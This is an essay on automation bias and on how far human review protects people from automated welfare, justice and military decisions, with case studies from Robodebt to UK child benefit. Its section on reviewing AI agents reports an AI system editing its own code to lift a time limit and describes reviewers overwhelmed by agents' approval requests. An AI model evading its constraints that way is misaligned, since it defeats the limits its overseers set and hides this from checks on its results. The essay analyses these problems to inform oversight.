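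Overrides also involved extra paperwork. A counsellor could accept the profile without doing anything further, but to change it she had to type a justification, which the ministry could later inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it registered all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a group that investigates automated decisions, reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

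Requiring a justification discourages careless or biased overrides and leaves a record that others can check. But the Polish system required a reason only from people who disagreed. Extra steps don't deter everyone, as the Allegheny County hotline showed, but staff there could defend an override by pointing to the correct records.

### When signing is the safer choice

Someone who follows a wrong recommendation can say that the system recommended it and that any colleague would have done the same. A mistaken override carries their own name and reasons. If an office punishes mistaken overrides more than mistaken approvals, a person who wants to avoid trouble will sign recommendations they think are wrong.

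Let p be the official's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Let F be the blame he expects for following a wrong recommendation, and O the blame he expects for overriding a right one. Signing then carries an expected blame of pF, and overriding carries (1 − p)O. Overriding is safer for him only if

p > O ÷ (O + F).

If an official would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding a recommendation and for wrongly following it, he protects himself best by overriding whenever he thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override carries five times as much blame, he needs to be more than 83% sure that the recommendation is wrong. On the figures used earlier, a bank entry reading "loan repayment" means an 82% chance that the refusal is wrong. The official could therefore find the entry, weigh it correctly and still protect himself by signing the refusal. Training him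 to recognise automation bias would not help, because he already knows the refusal is probably wrong. The time an override takes would raise the threshold further.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. AlgorithmWatch reports that Polish counsellors feared repercussions, but doesn't say how many faced any. The bail judges who became more likely to follow detention recommendations just before an election also seem to have been avoiding blame. If a judge releases a defendant against the tool's advice and he commits a crime, her opponents can easily attack her for it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for employees to rely on automation, especially when they stand to lose more by questioning the system than they expect to gain by checking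 it. This is an opinion article, although Spatola draws partly on his own experiments.

He found that systems that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them deliberate, were associated with greater reliance over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Having people judge before they see the system's answer may not be enough to prevent this, since the physicians who classified heart sounds did no better when they had to judge first.

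In an office, showing the recommendation first also affects how much work is left. If the software has already drafted the refusal letter, an official who agrees with it is finished, while one who disagrees has to start again and argue against a decision that already seems to have been made, instead of giving reasons for his own. Experiments that measure only judgement would miss this difference in effort.

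### Reading a low override rate

Two Spanish tools have similarly low reported override rates. VioGén helps police estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again, and so decide how much protection to give her. RisCanvi helps prison staff in Catalonia estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, which informs decisions about furlough and parole.

| System | What staff can change | Share left unchanged | Basis |
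|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | The assigned profile | 99.4% | Ministry figures published in 2015 |
| VioGén | The risk score | 95% | A study from 2014 |
| RisCanvi | The risk level | At least 95% | An official's estimate |

None of these rates shows by itself whether staff were deferring or the tool was right. The Polish rate of 0.58% could arise if the tool misclassified 0.6% of people and counsellors caught nearly all of the errors, or if it misclassified 20% and they caught one error in 34.

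Other evidence from Poland suggests that counsellors deferred. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. People who think so little of a tool would normally disagree with it more than once in 170 cases. Counsellors may have disliked the questionnaire without thinking particular profiles were wrong, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

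The rate also leaves out some of the counsellors' influence. They chose which of the standard answers to record, and the 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that a counsellor interviewing a homeless person might record "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. In one office, staff made sure that a homeless person went into the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who can choose the inputs can often get the result she wants without an override, so the log cannot distinguish her from one who simply accepts the computer's result.

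Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) interprets the 95% as a sign that officers were handing their judgement over to the system. Eticas, which had no access to the system's code or data, also cites a suggestion that officers are less likely to question the score when their workload rises. But the audit treats the 95% sometimes as a share of scores and sometimes as a share of officers, and these can differ widely. In Poland, counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

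An outsider cannot interpret the VioGén rate without knowing how often the unchanged scores were wrong. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that Spain has since overhauled the system, so a rate from 2014 may not describe how officers use it now.

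According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the official who estimated 95% agreement was referring to about 100 "validators", who decide whether the algorithm's risk level fits the information that colleagues have entered. A 2014 report found that RisCanvi rated 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of those who did not as low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher pointed out that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong.

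The three figures together imply that only about 11% of inmates reoffended. The rate was 18% among those rated medium or high risk and about 5% among those rated low risk. The rating was therefore informative, even though most people with a high rating never reoffended. Validators nearly always agreed with the tool, but confirming "medium risk" for someone with an 18% chance of reoffending is not necessarily a mistake.

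*Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, ICREA's profile of a computer scientist who has studied the Catalan tool, describes the tool as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. The similar accuracy supports the innocent explanation, since competent reviewers would agree with a competent tool most of the time. But if experts judging alone would be stricter, their agreement with the tool in 95% of cases suggests that it changes some of their decisions, though not necessarily for the worse.

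### Patriot and AEGIS

Comparing two armed services that run similar machines under different rules can show what an organisation contributes to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot air defence system with the US Navy's AEGIS. Both use radar to track incoming aircraft and missiles, and guide missiles to intercept them. Each can leave identification to a person, identify targets itself, wait for a person to approve an attack, or fire on its own unless a person stops it.

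Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. According to the guidance, operators facing a ballistic missile have very little time to decide. Critics said that training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given operators further reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

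In some of the incidents, the system identified a target wrongly and a person confirmed the attack. The Army had kept a human decision in the process, but its doctrine and training had prepared operators to react quickly and trust the machine.

The Navy puts more weight on human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do it manually even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

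People can also make mistakes by disregarding a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the AEGIS combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

The comparison shows that two organisations can assign very different roles to people who work with nearly the same technology. It is weaker evidence that those differences caused the accidents, because there were only a handful of accidents and nobody has compared the systems' error rates per engagement. The two services also face different threats. The 1991 manual appeared after the Vincennes disaster, so it does not show what that crew had learned. Under its rules, sailors were also to assume that a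 contact was an enemy if time was short and they received no correct identification signal, so teaching them to doubt their equipment would not protect a civilian aircraft in that situation.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become, by accident or by design, a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions.

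The idea describes a person who has formal control, lacks the practical means to prevent a failure, and takes most of the blame for it. An official who signs 25 refusals a day has formal control, but he may lack the means to prevent an error, depending on whether he had time to open the file. Whether he takes most of the blame depends on what the institution does after someone discovers the error.

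The Patriot incidents meet the first two conditions fairly well. Operators confirmed some of the attacks, but they had little time, and they had been trained to trust the screen, which showed a wrong identification. The case departs from Elish's description on the third condition. When the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, it described a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and found fault with the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The review spread responsibility across the organisation instead of leaving it with the operators. It was not a disciplinary hearing, so operators may still have suffered in other ways. But it shows that an investigation which examines training and displays can keep blame from falling automatically on the nearest person.

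Blame fell very differently in the British Post Office case, which Kahn and colleagues also describe. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. They were blamed for errors they could not control. The case fits Elish's idea only loosely, because the sub-postmasters were not reviewing the system's decisions.

Following the system can be safer for an official in the short term, yet still expose him to the blame Elish describes if the system's failures later come to light. A supervisor may ask about an override this month, while a scandal that exposes years of wrongful refusals is unlikely in any one official's career. The official has good reason to worry more about the supervisor, even if the scandal would be far worse for him.

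### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, plans how to reach it and carries out the steps with other software, such as a browser or a database. A reviewer who sees only the final output may miss a bad step. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the 2024 example of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which was supposed to run experiments within a time limit. When some took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Checking the experiment's result would not have revealed this.

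Checking the steps greatly increases the work. Suppose the benefits office replaces its tool with an agent that takes 12 steps per claim, such as requesting records, matching payments and drafting the letter. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 11% of claims contain at least one wrong step. An official with 25 claims a day has 300 steps to approve and about a minute and a half for each step. On average, three of the 300 are wrong. If the office then cuts its reviewers from 20 to five, each reviewer has 1,200 steps a day and 24 seconds per step, close to what Polish counsellors had for each question.

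*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can review and repeated requests for approval make the review reflexive. The problem may exist long before a failure gets through, so an absence of accidents would not show that review is working.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, a person supervising an agent has too much to follow: its plans, its reasoning, the tools it selects and the content it produces. The person must also repeatedly give it permission to continue. People tire of this and stop reading what they approve. They also lose skill as they hand over more of the work, like Bainbridge's plant operators. As agents become more capable, they produce even more work for these people to review, though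 their skills have declined.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using human approval. If a tired reviewer approves a confident summary without checking it, that approval may count as success, and further training may favour summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would check those summaries even less, producing more misleading approvals.

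The evidence for these steps varies widely. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment and cites research on automation bias, anchoring and loss of skill, most of which did not involve agents. On agents, it cites reports of approval fatigue and a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study documents shortcuts in reviewing, but it does not show that the developers were better reviewers before they used agents, which the claim about degradation requires.

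One study that Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but writing an essay is different from checking an agent's work. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting decline after doctors stopped using AI, which suggests that loss of skill is not inevitable. The feedback loop is an inference, and the paper labels it "potential". It is plausible because people are known to prefer and trust models that agree with them, but testing it would require tracking how carefully people review an agent and whether training on their approvals makes its work harder to check.

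Field evidence is only beginning to appear. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, finds that most earlier work is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers ran agents on set tasks and examined the results and logs afterwards. They conclude that people need enough knowledge, visibility and control to intervene in time, and that organisations should give reviewers the authority and resources to do so. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works are not independent.

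One objection is that people will learn to supervise agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder, but it does not show how much people could improve if they had fewer actions to approve and more time for each.

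## Benefit systems that acted on incomplete records

In four of the best-known welfare scandals, in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, a government agency demanded money from people or stopped their payments using records that lacked an important fact. The agencies gave their staff very different roles. In many cases nobody looked at the claim before the decision took effect, though commentators often cite these scandals as proof that officials trust computers too much.

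### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with the tax office's records, and demanded repayment from people whose figures did not match. The tax office's figures covered a whole year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, estimated fortnightly earnings by spreading a year's earnings evenly across the fortnights, a method called "income averaging".

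Consider a man who earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses his job and earns nothing in the next 13. He has earned 26,000 dollars, so averaging gives him 1,000 dollars in all 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200:

entitlement = 600 − 0.5 × (earnings − 200), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 600.

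He claims only while he is out of work, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives 600 dollars a fortnight. If he had earned his averaged income of 1,000 dollars in each of those fortnights, he would have been entitled to only 200. The computer therefore calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights, and he gets a demand for 5,200 dollars when he owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right total for some people. Suppose someone receives the benefit all year and earns 900 dollars in half the fortnights and 500 in the other half. Whether calculated from her actual or averaged earnings, her benefit falls by 500 dollars over each pair of fortnights, because her earnings always stay in the range where each extra dollar reduces her benefit by 50 cents. Averaging fails when earnings move in and out of that range, or when someone receives the benefit for only part of the year.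 A researcher who reported to the inquiry into the scheme explains on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that many recipients did not work standard full-time hours, and that students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the government's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the government removed human involvement from an existing process so that it could raise as many cases in a week as the department usually raised in a year. The inquiry considered this removal a key factor in the harm.

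APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019. In that time, according to Money magazine's *Court approves $1.7 billion settlement for robodebt victims*, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions rejected income averaging 29 times.

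The Australian government demanded at least 1.7 billion dollars from about 400,000 people, according to the law firm Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*. It had recovered 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). These debts had no proper legal basis. Some of the people may have been overpaid, but an annual income total could not show which ones. In June 2026 the court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation, as Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records.

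### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with quarterly wage reports, and also accused claimants of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched a computer system, MiDAS, in late 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) quotes a state document describing the system as designed to work without human intervention.

Suppose a woman earns 3,900 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the other seven. Her wage record does not show which weeks she worked, so averaging her wages over the quarter makes it look as if she earned 300 dollars in each week she reported having no work. Even a real discrepancy would not show that she meant to deceive anyone.

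Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found the system wrong 93% of the time. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate, the best-known figure about MiDAS, applies to cases in which the computer made the determination. The review does not support applying the rate to all 53,633 cases, which would give nearly 50,000 wrongful accusations. Bridge Michigan, a local news organisation, puts the number of people with valid claims whom the system flagged at 40,000.

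The State of Michigan's release *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a much lower rate for a review still in progress that May. The agency had re-examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases, upholding 7,582 and reversing 6,872, or 47.5%. These were probably not the cases behind the 93% figure, which the state had published five months earlier. They may have been the remaining cases, in which staff had played some part. If so, many errors remained despite human involvement, though the figures do not show what staff saw or how closely they looked.

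A reversal also does not prove that the claimant was entitled to the money. In 72% of the reversed cases, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages, which was often hard to get. Some of these claimants may have hidden wages, but the agency had accused all of them without evidence that could show whether they had.

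Local journalists spent about a year reporting on people wrongly accused of fraud, and the state's Auditor General published two critical reports in early 2016. In August 2015, the agency had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency promised that autumn to have employees double-check the system's findings. The auditors still found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better to the accused.

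### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a statistical model helped the tax authority choose which parents to check, while a separate rule determined how much they had to repay. Accounts of the affair often fail to distinguish between the model and the rule.

The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch nationals as an indicator of risk, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff who checked these applications received no explanation for the high scores.

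The checks ruined families because of the recovery rule. Suppose a mother's childcare cost 12,000 euros a year and the allowance covered 10,000. She had to pay the other 2,000 but had receipts for only 1,500. If the authority had reduced her allowance in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have owed about 417 euros. Instead, the authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. Because she could not prove that she had paid her full share, she lost her entitlement for the year and owed the whole 10,000 euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

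Even a fair and accurate model would therefore have exposed some parents to ruinous demands over a missing receipt. Parents could also enter the process without being selected by the model. Officials investigated childminding agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped the allowances of parents who used them, whether or not there was evidence against those parents. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on one such investigation, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, concerned 232 families. The files could show that a document was missing, but often not whether the parent had done anything wrong or even knew which document the authority wanted.

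The affair became a national scandal because the Ombudsman reported on it, a few members of parliament and a lawyer for the parents kept pursuing it, and the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL investigated it. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the compensation scheme later recognised many more.

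No one knows how much of the harm came from the model. To find out, researchers would have to separate the parents the model selected from those officials reached through an agency investigation, and then establish which of the first group a person would have selected anyway. The discrimination was wrong even when a parent kept her allowance after the check.

### UK child benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after their first claim HMRC may have no contact with them until the child turns 16. Some move abroad and keep receiving the money. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office, the interior ministry, check HMRC's list of claimants against international travel records.

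The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes in detail what went wrong. The travel records came mainly from information airlines collect before departure, so they could include people who had cancelled their trip. They covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. So did people from Northern Ireland who flew home to Dublin and drove across the border. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the records alone could not establish where someone lived.

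In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked each match against payroll records. They dropped anyone who still seemed to be employed in the UK, then suspended payments to the remaining claimants and asked them for evidence. HMRC had expected to use experienced staff for the first full rollout in August 2025, but had to rely on temporary workers. It thought the payroll check was too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Operational and policy staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment.

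The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

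The missing payroll check was the most publicised error, but it caused only part of the harm. The simplified version that HMRC brought back in October cleared 5,327 people, a little over a third of those eventually found eligible. Most of the others would have lost their payments for a time even if HMRC had run that check first. In the pilot, HMRC had also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible people, 39% of everyone whose payments it stopped. By regarding the pilot as a success, HMRC in effect accepted this error rate, and it took the high share of ineligible claims as support for stopping payments immediately.

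HMRC also lost track of what its system was doing. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout used data going back five years. Nobody had planned the change, and HMRC discovered it only after the rollout began, because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. The longer period made the system more likely to flag parents for an absence that ended before their child was born.

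In March 2026, HMRC withdrew the figure behind widespread press reports that 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants had been entitled to their money. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, had told parliament's Treasury Committee in January that HMRC had resumed payments to that many people (71%) by the end of December. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of Marks's letter, explains that the earlier data had wrongly included cases that HMRC had screened but never opened.

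In the latest count, which Marks (2026) sent to the committee in September, HMRC had found about 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible by 27 July, with 100 cases still open. About 61% of the people in closed cases had therefore been entitled to the payments HMRC stopped. In Northern Ireland the share was 90%, or 744 of 826.

HMRC ends the payments of people who never reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up on it. For travellers to most of Europe, the letter was 14 pages long and asked more than 70 questions. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

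The share of closed cases that ended in a finding of ineligibility rose from 8% in December 2025 to 41% by February. HMRC could clear an eligible person after a phone call, but it had to wait for others to reply or miss the deadline. The same pattern may affect the second rollout, which began in March 2026 and gives people a month to respond before HMRC stops any payment. Of the nearly 4,100 cases HMRC had opened, it had closed about 650 and found the claimant ineligible in almost half of those. That share could rise as it closes the rest.

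Claimants exposed the problem by phoning HMRC, which handled 74 calls about the exercise in the first week of September 2025 and 3,205 in the last week of October. HMRC's performance measures tracked ineligible claims and money saved but included no target for how claimants fared, and formal complaints about child benefit did not rise. Reporters at The Detail and the Guardian investigated the suspensions, and MPs took up the issue. HMRC then stopped opening cases and changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, far faster than the Australian government responded to Robodebt.

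### Whether these were cases of automation bias

In all four scandals, there is little published evidence that officials trusted an automated output over facts they had or could have found:

| Case | What staff did before the decision took effect | Evidence that staff deferred against contrary facts |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Nothing, where a debt rested on averaging alone | None about individual debts; officials had warnings about the method |
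| MiDAS | Nothing, where the computer decided | The reversal rate does not show what staff saw in other cases |
| Dutch affair | Checked high-scoring applications and applied the recovery rule | Staff did not know the reasons for scores; nobody has measured how often they deferred |
| UK child benefit | Suspended payments by hand | The process no longer required a payroll check first |

Where a computer decided alone, there was no official to show automation bias, though the people who designed the system or kept it in use might have. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* argues along these lines, and suggests that a dislike of uncertainty was one of many reasons so many people trusted the automated system despite constant criticism. But it also observes that many people recognised the scheme's flaws and did not challenge its output. The system had not misled those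 people, and fear of blame or loyalty to a policy would explain their silence at least as well as automation bias.

The scheme's history points more towards policy than misplaced trust. It began as a budget measure. According to LSJ, a legal journal, the Department of Social Services warned in early 2015 that averaging might require a change in the law. The proposal later put to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading. The subjects listed in Beach (2026), the settlement judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, include officials' and ministers' failure to discover that the scheme was unlawful, and their "knowledge of or reckless indifference to such unlawfulness". The case was settled, so the list is not a verdict on any individual. It does show that the dispute was about what the people in charge knew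 of the law and whether they cared, rather than how they interpreted a computer's output.

Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one of its agency investigations and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her legal advice, which is a different failure from accepting a risk score. Automation bias more plausibly affected the staff who checked high-scoring applications, since a high score with no reasons attached can lead people to look for something wrong. But proving this would require showing that they treated similar applications more leniently when the score was low.

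The UK case is the hardest to classify because a person took part in every suspension. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making and that staff followed guidance and suspended payments by hand. They opened 5,240 cases in the week of 20 October. HMRC's own systems held payroll records that could have cleared thousands of these people. The suspensions look like commission errors under Skitka's broad definition, which includes following a directive without verifying it.

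The guidance told staff to suspend first and verify later, and HMRC had judged the temporary workers unable to make the check, so few of them could have avoided the error by being more alert. The people who redesigned the process chose to replace the check with a data match. They gave a staffing shortage as their main reason and did not claim that the travel data had become reliable enough to use alone. If an institution can have automation bias, HMRC's rollout is a fair example, because the organisation knew how to make the check it replaced. Used this way, the term describes what HMRC did but does not explain why.

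Evidence about individual officials may be missing partly because investigators did not look for it. Auditors and judges ask whether an agency followed the law and managed its risks, but they rarely reconstruct what an official had on his screen and how long he looked at it. Some of the Michigan staff or Dutch reviewers may well have deferred to wrong outputs, as Skitka's students did. The scandals are poor evidence of how often this happens, and the experiments remain a better guide.

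The human step of suspending payments by hand did not protect 14,400 eligible families, because staff acted before anyone had gathered the missing facts. The payroll check and the telephone calls did far more to protect families because they added information that the travel records lacked.

### The Universal Credit trial

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) plans to trial machine learning in November 2026 to select claims for review in Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. Staff will still decide each claim. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC has discussed its travel data exercise with the DWP, which is considering using such data itself.

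A model that only selects claims for review does less damage when it is wrong than one that refuses them, provided that payments continue during the review. HMRC's system only selected claims for enquiry, but payment stopped the same day, so being selected felt much like being refused. The wording "staff keep the decision" does not specify when payment stops or what staff must find out before stopping it.

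Selection can also influence the review. Suppose the model selects 1,000 claims and 400 of them contain an overpayment. A reviewer who sees only these claims will soon expect to find something wrong in four of every ten, and may therefore take an unexplained deposit as a sign of overpayment. The DWP could test for this by mixing in claims chosen at random, without telling reviewers which are which. If reviewers found an overpayment more often for the same kind of deposit when they knew the model had selected the claim, that knowledge would be affecting their judgement.

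Reviewing a random sample of claims would also reveal overpayments that the model misses. Reviewers who check only the claims the model selects might find that 400 in 1,000 were wrong, but they cannot tell whether they would have found 40 or 300 in a random 1,000.

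## Uniform decisions: less noise, hidden differences and shared errors

Robodebt applied the same faulty method to everyone, so its error reached hundreds of thousands of people. But treating everyone the same way is one of the best reasons to automate. Two claimants with the same income and rent should receive the same benefit whichever official handles their claim, but human officials often reach different decisions.

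In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between decisions on cases that officials ought to decide alike. At one insurance company they describe, two underwriters pricing the same policy typically differed by 55%, although executives had expected about 10%. Customers could not have noticed the difference because each saw only one price.

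Some variation in decisions is justified, since two claimants with identical bank records may be in different circumstances. To measure noise, an office therefore has to give the same file to several officials.

The statistical argument for reducing noise rests on a formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Because the formula squares each error, one error of 100 euros counts as much as a hundred errors of 10 euros. Bias and noise contribute to the total in the same way, so an office can make its decisions more accurate by reducing the scatter between officials, even if their shared bias remains.

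### What an average conceals

Suppose officials set monthly awards that scatter around the right amount with a standard deviation of 100 euros and no bias. The mean squared error of these awards is 10,000. A new tool sets exactly the right amount for 90% of claimants and 190 euros too little for the other 10%. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 190², or 3,610, so it appears to have removed almost two-thirds of the error.

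| Claimants | Mean squared error, officials | Mean squared error, tool |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% | 10,000 | 0 |
| The 10% | 10,000 | 36,100 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 3,610 |

For one claimant in ten, the error is now more than three times as large as before, and it never averages out. If a different official reassessed a claimant every month, some awards would be too high and others too low, and her total for the year would typically be within about 350 euros of the right amount. With the tool, a claimant in that tenth loses 2,280 euros a year.

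Breaking the tool's overall error into bias and noise does not reveal this. Its awards are on average 19 euros too low, which contributes 361 (19 squared) to the total, and the remaining 3,249 (57 squared) appears as noise of 57 euros. The result looks like a small bias with moderate scatter, although the tool gives the same person the same wrong answer every time. Adding 19 euros to every award would remove the average bias, but it would overpay 90% of claimants and leave the rest 171 euros short.

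Once someone finds the fault, a programmer can correct it for everybody, whereas no single change would remove the variation between officials' decisions. But finding it requires comparing errors across groups, and the office can compare only the groups it records. If the fault affects people whose employers pay them on irregular dates, and nobody records pay dates, comparisons by age, sex or nationality might not reveal it.

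### When disagreement disappears

An office can also learn from disagreements between its officials. Suppose two officials independently decide the same sample of files, and each chooses correctly between paying and refusing 85% of the time. They disagree on about 26% of the files. The second official decides correctly on 85% of the files the first gets wrong, so reviewing the disagreements would uncover most of the first official's mistakes.

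If both officials now follow a tool that is right 95% of the time, their accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, and they make a third as many mistakes. But they also never disagree, so disagreement no longer helps reveal the mistakes that remain. Their rate of agreement rises from 74% to 100%, and a manager who uses it to measure accuracy will overestimate the improvement.

The same confusion can affect the tool's test results. If the office checks recommendations against final decisions, and officials sign whatever the tool recommends, the tool scores 100%. The claimant whose brother repaid a loan goes into the records as a confirmed case of undeclared income. If the office trains its next model on those records, that model will learn to flag people like her.

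Outcomes could reveal mistaken decisions, but nobody observes them for the people an institution refuses or detains. Angelova and colleagues got around this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, and *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* also relies on differences between judges. If every judge followed one tool exactly, the noise would disappear, but every defendant above the tool's threshold would stay in jail, so nobody could observe the outcomes needed to check that threshold.

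### One score and 563 judges

A shared tool makes decisions uniform only if people use it in the same way, and judges in Kentucky did not. A law that took effect in June 2011 required them to consider a risk score when they first set bail. It also made release without a financial bond the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though a judge could depart from the default by giving a reason.

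The score came from a 12-item checklist. Having no verified local address added 2 points, for example, and facing a new charge while another case was pending added 7. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Two officers with the same facts would therefore compute the same score, but the judge then had a few minutes to decide how to use it.

According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share of defendants released before trial rose by 4 percentage points, but it would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the tool. Release without bail money rose more, by 13 points in the first months (The Intercept, 2020), presumably because some of these defendants would otherwise have paid bail and been released anyway. More than half of the 13-point gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky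 and Virginia?* (2018) quotes Stevenson and Doleac's finding of "tremendous variation across judges" in how far they followed the tool.

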